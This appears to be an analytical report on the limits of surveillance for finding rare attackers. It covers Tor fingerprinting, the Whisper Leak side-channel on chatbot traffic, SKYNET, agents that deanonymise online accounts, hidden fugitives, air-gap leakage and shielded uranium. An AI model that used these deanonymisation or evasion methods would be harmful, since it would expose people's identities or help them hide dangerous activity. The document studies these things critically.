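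Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) argued in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* that the earlier study had handicapped the attacker. It had trained the software at the last computer on the route, where an observer can tell which website someone is visiting but not which page. They ran a guard instead, recorded real users' traffic without trying to identify anyone, and mixed in their own automated visits to target pages. Among more than 800,000 recordings, the best software recognised 92% of the target visits with 96% precision.

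That is a strong result, but one visit in 11 was to a target page. The figures imply a false alarm rate of about 0.4% and a likelihood ratio of about 217. If one visit in 1,000 were to a target page, the same software's precision would be about 18%. At one in 10,000, it would be about 2%.

Repeated visits might help the attacker, because Tor users usually keep the same guard for months. But the mistakes would be correlated, because a harmless page that resembles a target will do so every time. Tor can also split a connection between two routes, so that only part of the traffic passes through each guard. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, this reduced the share of target visits that the attacker recognised to 52%, though an attacker whose guard was fast enough to carry the larger share of the traffic still recognised 88%.

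### Guessing what someone asked a chatbot

Chatbots usually send a reply as they write it, often one word or word fragment at a time. Encryption hides the letters but barely changes the length of each piece, so an eavesdropper can record the sequence of lengths and pauses. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this sequence reveals the topic. They asked each of 28 language models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, 100 times per question, and 11,716 questions on other topics. They then trained software to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing.

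McDonald and Bar Or projected how the attack would perform if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, projected precision was 100% if the attacker accepted catching only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. If the attacker tried to catch half of them, projected precision stayed at 100% for eight of those models but fell to between 0.2% and 10.5% for the other nine.

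A single false alarm may explain some of these falls. One false alarm among about 2,300 harmless test questions would give a precision of exactly 10.5%, and 2,300 is about a fifth of the harmless questions the researchers collected. A test that small couldn't establish a precision of 100% either. If the true false alarm rate were one in 2,000, the test would still show no false alarms almost one time in three, but software that caught 20% of the target conversations would have a precision below 4%.

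McDonald and Bar Or also warned that their projections went well beyond what they had tested. They thought real attackers might do better by collecting more training data, recording longer conversations and watching the same user repeatedly. Adding random padding, sending several words together and inserting dummy packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. OpenAI and Microsoft have added padding, which McDonald and Bar Or thought probably made the attack impractical for now.

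The attack matters most to a watcher who can't get the conversation from the chatbot company, such as a foreign spy agency. A state that could order the company to hand over its records would learn far more by reading them. Even a correct guess about the topic doesn't reveal why the person asked, since students, accountants and novelists also ask about money laundering.

### SKYNET

*Pattern-of-life analysis* means inferring who someone is, or what they are doing, from their routine movements and contacts. An unusually well-documented example is SKYNET, an NSA programme that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces a June 2012 presentation about the programme that Edward Snowden leaked.

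The analysts had seven phones they believed belonged to couriers. They wanted to find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan, without tracing the calls of those seven. The software used 80 measurements of each phone's activity. According to The Intercept (2015), the behaviours of interest included trips between certain cities, overnight journeys, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and receiving calls but never making any.

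To test the software, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers' phones and checked whether it could tell the seventh from 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They repeated this with each courier's phone left out in turn. Their first method measured how closely a phone resembled the average courier's. A better method, a random forest, combined the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions learned from a random part of the data.

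The false alarm rates below come from the slides and apply to a threshold at which the software misses half the couriers. The last column is based on an assumed 100 couriers among the 55 million phones, of whom the software would find 50.

| Method | False alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged | Innocent phones per courier found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | 220,000 |
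| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1,980 |
| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 88 |

The last row's likelihood ratio of 6,250 would be remarkable if it held up. It is far above that of the courtroom tools, and some agencies would willingly check 88 phones to find one of bin Laden's messengers. But the software may have learned partly what the analysts found interesting. The extra training examples were phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the analysts had kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

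Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* recounts the data scientist Patrick Ball's criticism that the NSA's test relied on just seven known couriers. Missing half of seven means missing three or four, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The test therefore can't show how many unknown couriers the software would miss, especially if they behaved differently from the seven.

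The analysts also ran the software on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance. Random choice would have produced fewer than one, according to the copy of the slides published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The software had therefore found a real pattern, though not necessarily the one the analysts wanted. The phones already under surveillance included some that supposedly belonged to members of the Taliban and of Pakistan's spy agency, so the software may have been finding people who interested the NSA for various reasons.

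The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed bin Laden several times. His work required him to travel to the same places as couriers and call some of the same people, so more phone records of the same kind would probably have made him look more suspicious. The slide listed his employer but still labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. He already had a watchlist number, so the label probably did not originate with SKYNET.

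Flagging Zaidan may still have been useful. Someone who regularly meets al-Qaeda's leaders could lead a spy agency to them without being a member, and bin Laden worried that the Americans might be following Zaidan. The software arguably worked as a way of finding leads, but it failed as a way of deciding who was a terrorist in the most prominent case in the presentation.

Nobody outside the agencies knows how they used the scores. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* repeated an analysis by the technology site Ars Technica, which argued that the system was virtually certain to generate thousands of false leads and might get innocent people killed. The first claim agrees with the arithmetic above, but the second depends on what happened after a phone was flagged. American drone strikes relied partly on phone metadata, and Michael Hayden, a former director of both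 the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". But the slides label the findings preliminary and do not mention a strike, and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the information. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, the Guardian writer Martin Robbins disputed both The Intercept's and Ars Technica's accounts.

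### Matching anonymous accounts to people

SKYNET reduced each phone's activity to 80 measurements, whereas language models can work with ordinary text, which contains far more detail. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify the people behind anonymous online accounts. In their main test, they applied a four-stage method to search about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, for 987 people whose LinkedIn profiles they had.

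1. *Extract.* A language model reads each account's posts and summarises the details that might identify its owner, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. *Search.* Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and finds the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. *Reason.* One model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none of them. A stronger model then compares the chosen account with the profile in detail.
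4. *Calibrate.* The stronger model states how confident it is, and the system names a match only if the confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.

At 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which compared people on 332 fixed attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. It was adapted from a well-known attack that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Without the reasoning stage, the new method found only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model reason about a short list.

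Lermen and colleagues also built an agent that searched the web by itself. Given edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users, it correctly named 226 (67%) and wrongly named 25. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, and the agent took minutes to do work that might take an investigator hours. A state could try to name the owners of a million suspicious accounts for $1 million to $4 million. A million of the $1,000 follow-ups in the earlier example would cost $1 billion, though they would also have to establish whether each person was dangerous.

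These results weaken the argument that rare targets can't be reliably identified by inference. Each LinkedIn profile had about 89,000 possible matches, nearly all of them wrong. Reaching 99% precision therefore requires a likelihood ratio of about 8.8 million, or 23 bits of evidence. A search for a one-in-a-million plotter needs almost the same ratio to reach 90% precision. Ordinary posts about work and hobbies contained that much evidence for nearly half the people in the test, and the older method used hardly any of it.

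The method also still works fairly well as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated this to 27% among 100 million, which is only a rough guess.

The researchers also considered what would happen if most of the people they searched for had no matching account. They split the histories of users on Reddit, a large discussion site, into an earlier and a later part, which the system had to reunite. They calculated that the system would still find at least 9% of the true matches at 90% precision even if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find.

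This last figure is much less secure than the 45%. It requires the system to wrongly name someone in no more than about one in a million searches that have no match, but the researchers ran just 5,000 such searches. The calculation therefore seems to rest on a threshold at which they saw no such errors. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, they would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none, and precision would be about 4% instead of 90%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare.

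The people in the main test weren't trying to conceal who they were when they wrote their posts, either. Their Hacker News pages linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. Lermen and colleagues removed names, links and other direct identifiers, but they say their tests may still overstate how many truly anonymous users the method would find.

People who reveal less are harder to match. In a test on Reddit users, the method compared the films they discussed in two sets of posts. At 99% precision, it matched 17% of users who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both sets, but 1.2% of those who had mentioned only one. The method has no text to analyze if someone posts nothing, and a careful plotter could ask a language model to rewrite every post in a neutral style and leave out personal details.

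Agents have had some success identifying people from partly anonymized text. Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the interviews in which scientists discussed their past research, and judged that it correctly named nine of the scientists, though they could not fully verify the matches. Scientists are also easier to identify than most people because they publish papers about the work they describe.

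The system's most important limitation is that it matched identities and did not look for intentions. It compared two descriptions of the same person to see whether the city, job and hobbies agreed. A state looking for an unknown plotter has only one description, and no reliable account of what a plotter's posts should look like. Researchers could check their results against thousands of known answers, whereas SKYNET's analysts had seven. The 23 bits that identified the writer of a set of posts might contain no information about whether that person was planning an attack.

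Matching is more useful once something else has raised suspicion. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, it failed to notice the attacker's second account. The divided Reddit histories are a rough test of finding such an account, because the system had to link a person's old posts to ones written at least a year later. Among 10,000 candidates, it found 67% of the matches at 90% precision and 38% at 99%. But those users had written at least 100 comments in each period and had no reason to disguise themselves in the second.

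## How have small groups and lone attackers stayed hidden for years?

Software that matches writing to its author needs another sample of that person's writing for comparison. For 17 years the FBI had no such sample for Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who lived alone in a Montana cabin. Between 1978 and 1995 he placed or mailed 16 bombs, killing three people and injuring 23, according to Good Morning America. ABA Journal describes the investigation as one of the most expensive in the FBI's history, with few solid leads.

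In 1995 Kaczynski demanded that newspapers print his 35,000-word manifesto. The FBI hoped publishing it would lead to his capture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* recounts. Linda Patrik, the wife of Kaczynski's brother David, recognised ideas in the manifesto from Kaczynski's letters. David hesitated for months before he told the authorities, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He was suspect number 2,416, according to BBC's *'The Unabomber's ego may have led to his downfall'* (2026).

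The table compares him with five other cases of long concealment and with Aum Shinrikyo, a large and conspicuous Japanese sect that the police still failed to stop.

| Case | People involved | Time hidden | What the authorities already had | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski | 1 | 17 years | Bomb fragments, letters, later the manifesto | His family recognised his ideas |
| 17 November, Greece | At least 15 | 27 years | Statements, and bullets that linked the attacks | A bomb exploded early |
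| National Socialist Underground (NSU), Germany | 3, plus helpers | Nearly 14 years | The members' names, and informants close to them | A bank robbery went wrong |
| Anthrax letters, United States | 1, according to the FBI | About 7 years | The letters and the spores | Genetic tests pointed to one laboratory flask |
| Osama bin Laden | A household and a few couriers | Over 9 years | His name and face, and a courier's alias | The CIA traced the courier |
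| Daniela Klette, Germany | 1, with two alleged accomplices | Over 30 years | Her name, old photographs and DNA | A tip from the public |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | Over 10,000 members, few of whom knew of the weapons | Nearly 9 months between its two main nerve gas attacks | Traces of the gas near its compound | The second attack |

### Why the concealment held

Bin Laden and Klette were already known by name, so they had to hide only their locations. Bin Laden cut himself off from telephones and the internet, so he left almost no metadata. The CIA found his compound in 2010 by following a courier but never got a clear look at him there. Before the raid in May 2011, officials' estimates of the chance that he was inside ranged from about 40% to 95%.

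Klette, whom prosecutors suspect of belonging to the left-wing Red Army Faction, lived much more openly. DW's *Germany* (2026) reports that she took dance lessons in Berlin and went on holidays abroad under a false name. A terrorism researcher told DW that several people probably knew who she was but would never have talked. In May 2026 a court sentenced her to 13 years in prison for a series of robberies. She has never confirmed that she belonged to the group.

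Police also knew the names of the NSU's members, but not that they were murderers. The three neo-Nazis fled in 1998 after police found explosives in a garage they used. Between 2000 and 2007 they killed nine men from immigrant families and a policewoman. Detectives knew that the same pistol had killed all nine men, but spent years investigating organised crime and the victims' own relatives. In 2006 a Bavarian police profiler suggested that the killer might simply hate Turks, but other investigators resisted the idea. The domestic intelligence services had paid informants among the fugitives' associates. Yet nobody connected the missing bomb-makers to the murders until two of the three died after a robbery in 2011.

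Investigators also pursued the wrong person over the anthrax letters, which killed five people in 2001. The FBI spent years investigating one scientist, who later received a settlement of about $5.8 million from the government. It then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who had helped analyse the letters. An insider is hard to identify because the job already involves handling dangerous material. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the case. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

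The Greek group 17 November survived for so long partly because policing was weak. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that early efforts were so ineffective that some experts suspected the ruling socialists included sympathisers. After the group murdered a British military attaché in 2000, Greece strengthened its counterterrorism police and offered large rewards. Two years later, a bomb went off in the hands of Savvas Xiros, a painter of religious icons. The Christian Science Monitor's *How 'November 17' was foiled* reports that a gun beside him came from a police officer whom the group had attacked in 1984. Xiros talked in hospital, and within a month the police had broken up the group. The minister in charge said the new methods had been essential, and they may well explain why the other arrests followed so quickly, but the first arrest was the result of luck.

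Aum Shinrikyo had almost none of these advantages. It had businesses, compounds and thousands of followers, and people already suspected it of murdering a lawyer and his family. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve gas, in Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. By November they had found traces of sarin by-products in soil near an Aum compound, but they were wary of confronting a registered religion and were slow to pool their evidence. They eventually planned raids for 22 March 1995. Aum expected the raids, and on 20 March it released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing at least 13 people.

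### Why size matters

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and a watcher might notice a call or meeting between any two members. Five people make ten pairs and 50 make 1,225. In real groups, far fewer pairs communicate, because most members never need to speak to most others. The number of potential informers grows more slowly, in proportion to *n*, but keeping members apart reduces it only if some of them also know less.

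Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret can last. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of giving it away in a year, the chance that nobody does so that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats the chance that somebody does as a yearly rate, so the probability that the secret has leaked after *t* years is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

He estimated *p* from three American scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, he used the agency's whole staff of 30,000 and a period of six years. That gives about four leaks per million people per year. For bad forensic science at the FBI, he used 500 people and six years, which gives a rate 60 times as high. The third case, in which American health officials left Black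 men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate as PRISM.

Applying these rates to a secret kept for ten years gives the following results.

| People | Possible pairs | Chance of a leak, lowest rate | Chance of a leak, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | 18% | 99.9% |

Grimes wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse. The numbers are much less believable for small groups. At the lowest leak rate, five people would have an even chance of keeping their secret for about 34,000 years.

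The estimates of *p* are the weakest part of the model. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the PRISM figure counts everyone at the NSA, including janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or tens of people knew. If 300 knew, the leak rate would be 100 times higher. Robbins also objected that there were only three examples, none of them a small conspiracy of ten or 20 people.

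Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, pointed out a bias in the other direction. All three of Grimes's cases were exposed, and nobody can count the secrets that never were, so the true leak rate might be lower. The cases also have little in common. The syphilis researchers had published their work in medical journals, while Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the model is about conspirators who leak, but none of the three people who exposed these scandals was a conspirator. Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might bias the result, but thought his high estimates of the number of people involved more than made up for it.

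The original paper also contained a mathematical error. In its graphs, the chance that a secret had already leaked fell as conspirators died, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equation. The results for groups of constant size, including the table above, did not change.

A more basic problem with applying the model to terrorists is that *p* varies so much between people. 17 November included three brothers, and Klette's friends apparently kept quiet for decades, while many other plotters give themselves away within weeks. As the Aum case shows, a leak also may not end the plot, because someone in authority has to believe it and act.

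### How most plots come to light

Famous fugitives are known for how long they stayed hidden, so they may not be typical. Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011), in *Building on Clues*, looked for every publicly known plot between 1999 and 2009 to cause casualties or catastrophic damage at American targets outside war zones. They found 86, and 68 of these failed before the attack. The first clue came from the public in 20 of the 68 cases, federal law enforcement in 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence work in 13.

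Many of the clues were not subtle. In 12 cases a member of the public reported the plot, and in another 12 the plotters tried to recruit someone who was an informant or undercover agent. Police found 12 more by chance while investigating robberies, traffic offences and other crimes. Links to other investigations or intelligence files triggered the full investigation in only three cases. Dahl (2011) similarly argued in *The Plots that Failed* that authorities usually stop plots by getting precise information about particular people, often from local police work, and seldom by relying on a brilliant analyst to connect faint clues.

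START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) gives surveillance a larger role. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, studied 121 plots since 1993 and found that the authorities or others had wholly or partly foiled at least 82% of them. Surveillance was the main method in 36% of the foiled plots, informants in 29%, and tips from the community or family in 17%. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Strom and colleagues counted the first clue and START counted what mainly stopped the plot. Police often start watching someone because of a tip. START's figures don't separate the monitoring of known suspects from broader searches.

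Both studies rely on public sources, so they probably miss some secret intelligence successes. They also include sting operations, in which undercover officers supplied fake weapons to people who might never have managed an attack on their own. Including these stings makes the share of plots foiled higher than it would be for capable attackers.

Lone attackers are more likely than groups to carry out their plots. Strom and colleagues found that nearly 30% of plots by one person reached the attack, compared with 16% of plots by groups. START found that 63% of "lone wolves" had at least some success, but this figure is high partly because START excludes anyone who dealt face to face with people they took to be fellow believers, including undercover officers. A solitary plotter who falls for such a sting therefore does not count as a lone wolf. Two thirds of the plots in START's data involved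 one person, but only 14% involved someone who met its definition of a lone wolf.

More recent figures are less reassuring. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, and could link only 12 of the 92 people involved to a specific group. The count includes violence driven by personal grievances or by online groups that admire killing, so it doesn't show that the police have become worse at stopping terrorism. The small number of known group links suggests that much of today's violence comes from people with no organisation for an informant to join.

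### How often attackers tell someone

A person acting alone has no accomplice to betray them, but often confides in somebody. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2017) studied 55 lone-actor terrorists and found that most gave away their motives or capabilities months or even years ahead. The London defence think tank RUSI (2016) reached a similar conclusion from 120 cases in Europe. In another set of 119 lone actors, 64% had family or friends who knew of their specific intention to commit terrorism.

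Mass shooters disclose somewhat less. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* examined 170 American perpetrators from 1966 to 2019 and found that 79 (46%) had told someone they intended violence, though only 35 had mentioned a mass shooting specifically. Even so, these rates are thousands of times higher than Grimes's model would give for one person over a year, which is good evidence that his estimates don't apply to this sort of secret.

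Of the 79, 52 had spoken in person and ten had written online. The period includes decades without the internet, so the online share is probably higher now. But a state that read every message and heard no conversations would still miss many of these warnings.

Threats are also much more common than attacks. *The Base Rate Study* surveyed 2,108 members of the public, of whom 7.8% said they had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. In the imaginary country of 100 million adults, that would be 7.8 million witnesses. Friends and relatives can filter these threats in ways software can't easily copy, because they know when someone's behaviour has changed. The Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks* examined more than 600 mass-attack plots and found that public reporting stopped almost two thirds of those that were foiled.

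The most disciplined attackers give no useful warning. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* examines the man who murdered 11 people in Pittsburgh in 2018. He had posted hateful messages for months, but he posted only one that revealed a plan to attack, about a minute before he entered the synagogue.

### Would today's tools have found them sooner?

Face search would probably have helped most in Klette's case. In December 2023 a podcast asked the journalist Michael Colborne to look for her, and he used face-matching software to compare 30-year-old photographs of her with pictures online. DW reports that he found her in about half an hour, in photographs a Berlin capoeira studio had posted on Facebook. The police arrested her two months later.

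Police attributed the RAF fugitive's arrest to a tip they had received in November, before Colborne's search, according to JURIST's *German authorities arrest far-left RAF militia fugitive member in Berlin* (2024), although DW headlined its account "Caught by AI". Face-search software could still have found her years earlier if someone had tried it once the pictures were online. BusinessWorld's *Journalists used AI to trace German far-left militant well before police pounced* reports that defenders of the police said strict privacy laws limited police use of such tools. Face search would not have helped find bin Laden, who stayed behind the walls of his compound.

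Kaczynski sent his manifesto in June 1995 and was in custody nine months later, so even if text analysis had identified him the day it arrived, the 17-year search would have been only nine months shorter. His earlier letters to newspapers and victims would have given software much less to analyze. The best samples for comparison were private letters, some of them in a trunk at the family home in Chicago. An ordinary police force with today's software could not have made the match, but a state that had copied everyone's mail for decades could have.

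DNA genealogy might have identified him much earlier if he had left usable DNA on a bomb or an envelope. Investigators upload a crime-scene sample to a family-history database, find distant cousins of the unknown person, and work through the family trees to a suspect. In 2018 Californian police used this method to catch a man who had committed murders and rapes in the 1970s and 1980s. But the sample has to come from the right person. While hunting for the policewoman's killers in the NSU case, German police spent two years chasing a woman whose DNA had turned up at about 40 crime scenes because she had contaminated the police's cotton swabs while working at the factory that made them.

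Cameras and phone records would have been most dangerous to 17 November, because it attacked so often. Hardly anyone would have been near several of its attacks by chance, so a phone or face that turned up at each of them would have stood out. Careful members would have left their phones at home and hidden their faces, but they would have had to do so without a mistake for 27 years. The NSU took a similar risk, and cameras near a 2004 bombing in Cologne recorded two of its members with bicycles. Better software might have matched them to their old wanted photographs, though the footage was poor and both men wore caps.

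Someone who attacks only once gives investigators no series of events to compare, and the anthrax sender posted letters on only two known occasions. The US Postal Service now photographs the outside of the mail it handles, and genetic work that took years after 2001 would now take weeks. Investigators today might therefore get much sooner to the flask that the FBI identified as the source of the spores, but by the FBI's account more than 100 people had access to its contents. Laboratory entry records also showed that Bruce Ivins, the scientist the FBI blamed for the attacks, had worked unusually late in the weeks before the mailings. He said he went there to escape a difficult home life.

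## What can be hidden underground, under water or off the network?

According to the FBI, the anthrax sender worked in an army laboratory and so never had to hide one. A group that builds its own laboratory, weapons store or computing centre has to hide the place as well as the people. Working machines give off heat, sound, radio waves or radiation. These can produce a *signature*, the engineering term for a measurable trace that distinguishes a hidden site from its surroundings.

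### How a signature sinks into the background

Distance and shielding both weaken a signal. A signal that spreads evenly in all directions is a hundredth as strong at ten times the distance. Shielding absorbs a fixed fraction per layer, so if each metre of soil absorbs 90% of the signal that reaches it, five metres let through one part in 100,000. A sensor on the surface also picks up traffic, weather, radio stations and natural radiation, and burying the source does not reduce this background. At some depth, the signal becomes smaller than the background's ordinary variation.

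A repeating signal can be detected even when it is weaker than the background noise, because averaging the repetitions reduces the random noise but preserves the signal. Suppose a receiver seven metres from a computer needs one second to detect a repeating radio signal. At 700 metres the signal has a ten-thousandth of the power, so the receiver needs 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A well-built metal room can cut the power by a factor of about ten billion. If the computer were inside such a room, a receiver seven metres away would need more than 300 years.

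Averaging assumes that the signal keeps repeating and the noise is perfectly random. Real backgrounds drift as the weather changes or a neighbour buys a new fridge, and averaging doesn't remove drift. Better analysis can extend a sensor's range, sometimes a long way, but only if the signal can still be distinguished from the drift.

### Computers with no connection

An *air gap* is the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks. It removes the packet sizes and timings that reveal much about encrypted traffic, but the machine still emits stray radio waves. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a modified television could use these waves to reproduce the picture on a computer screen from hundreds of metres away. Newer screens emit less, but in 2004 the Cambridge researcher Markus Kuhn read text from a flat screen ten metres away, through three plasterboard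 walls.

Malware can be designed to make a computer leak data. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many ways to do this, including the three below.

| What the malware controls | Greatest distance in tests | Highest speed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from the memory chips | 7 metres | 1,000 bits a second |
| Noise from the cooling fans | 8 metres | 900 bits an hour |
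| Heat, measured by a neighbouring computer | 40 centimetres | 8 bits an hour |

At eight bits an hour, a 128-bit encryption key would take 16 hours to leak. A spy who has already put malware on the right machine might accept that delay. But these ranges are too short for finding an unknown computer, since the watcher has to know which room to put the receiver in.

An air-gapped computer system, which has no connection to outside networks, is easier to reach through a person than by radio. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, although the plant's control system had no internet connection. Somebody probably carried it in on a USB stick.

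### Shielded uranium

Highly enriched uranium, the easiest material to make into a simple nuclear bomb, is only slightly radioactive. Half a millimetre of lead stops half of its main gamma rays, and one centimetre lets through about one in a million. A smuggler could cancel out a thousandfold improvement in a state's detectors by adding another five millimetres of lead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses 25 kilograms as its benchmark for one bomb. That much uranium would make a ball about the size of a large grapefruit.

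Heavy shielding is itself detectable, because lead shows up on an X-ray as a dense block. Inspectors can also fire neutrons or high-energy X-rays at a container and look for the radiation uranium gives off in response. Both methods work at close range on one container at a time. Plutonium is harder to hide than uranium because it emits many more neutrons, which pass easily through lead.

In 2002 and again in 2003, ABC News shipped seven kilograms of depleted uranium to American ports inside a lead-lined pipe. Depleted uranium can't fuel a bomb, but it looks much like weapons-grade uranium to screening equipment when both are shielded by lead. Customs officers selected both shipments for screening and missed the uranium. Officials replied that their equipment would have detected weapons-grade uranium, but the physicists advising ABC disputed this.

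### Will the oceans become transparent?

Navies spend far more on concealment than any terrorist group could. Missile submarines are built to stay hidden for months so that no enemy can destroy them in a surprise attack. Seawater quickly absorbs light and ordinary radio waves, so the main way to find a submarine is to listen for it.

Some analysts expect this to change. At a March 2026 hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a speaker described heavy Chinese investment in seabed sensors, underwater drones and ocean mapping. The Guardian described a "drumbeat" of announcements about submarine detection, most of them Chinese and many speculative. The analysts' reasoning is sound enough. A submarine also disturbs the water and the Earth's magnetic field, and AI could combine faint signals from thousands of cheap sensors, even if no single signal would be convincing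 alone. In 2020 a group at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would likely become transparent by the 2050s.

Recent Western assessments are mostly sceptical about the near term. Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. It found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, offered a real improvement, and that this improvement was incremental. It concluded that none of the technologies posed a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are now hard to find. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) similarly concluded that physics keeps the seas "far from transparent" for now. In O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026), Bruce Jones of Brookings pointed to physical limits on the range, speed and amount of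 communication with underwater drones. Those limits would also apply to a swarm of drones trying to report a submarine it had found.

The ocean is so large that a modest improvement in detection matters little. If a microphone can pick up a quiet submarine five kilometres away, it covers about 79 square kilometres, so a patrol area of a million square kilometres would need nearly 13,000 microphones. Software that doubled the range would cut the number to about 3,200. But in open water, doubling the range means recognising a sound a quarter as strong, so a designer who removed three quarters of the submarine's noise would bring the number back to nearly 13,000. Designers may have AI too. According to Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*, the US Navy is exploring AI-assisted design for a stealthier attack submarine.

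Sanchez and the Australian group disagree less than they appear to, because Sanchez is writing about the near term and the group about the 2050s. The American missile submarines now under construction are due to serve into the 2080s. If AI speeds up research on sensors as much as it has sped up mathematics, a forecast based on past progress in sonar could be badly wrong, though faster research would also help make submarines quieter.

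Submarine crews may be easier to observe than their boats. In January 2025 Le Monde reported that sailors at France's missile-submarine base had recorded their runs on the fitness app Strava. Gaps in the records suggested when particular crews had gone on patrol, but not where they went.

### Three secret nuclear programmes

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile Iraq employed thousands of people in a secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors could examine only the buildings and material Iraq had declared. Iraq enriched uranium mainly with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. A defector described the programme to the Americans after the war. In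 June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military base, and Iraq admitted to the programme the next month.

Syria hid a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates in the 2000s. Builders put a plain outer shell around it to disguise its shape and ran its cooling water through underground pipes, so it had no cooling tower. American analysts saw the building in satellite pictures but did not work out what it was. Then Israel obtained photographs of the inside, reportedly by copying them from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna, and bombed the site in September 2007. The reactor had not started operating, so it had produced no heat or radioactive gas to detect.

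Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, apparently aware that the United States, Britain and France had found it, and the three countries revealed it publicly a few days later. Western officials said they had been watching the tunnelling for years. The tunnels alone could have been for missiles or ammunition, and officials have never fully explained how they learned the site's purpose.

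Newer tunnels pose the same problem. In satellite pictures of a mountain north of Isfahan where Iran is digging, Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, identified new roads, five tunnel entrances, piles of excavated rock and a small enclosure that was probably for explosives. The builders had started on the mountain's western face but abandoned those tunnels within months. The rock from them was a different colour, so Lair suggested that the geology might have been bad for tunnelling. The tunnels may lie 150 to 200 metres deep or more, compared with 80 to 100 metres at Fordow. Lair guesses that the site is a missile base, but confirming this means waiting for the buildings that usually stand above one. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reported that a Washington think tank was also unsure of the site's purpose. Pickaxe Mountain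 itself, another deeply buried site, had more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year, according to Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*.

### Iran's missing uranium

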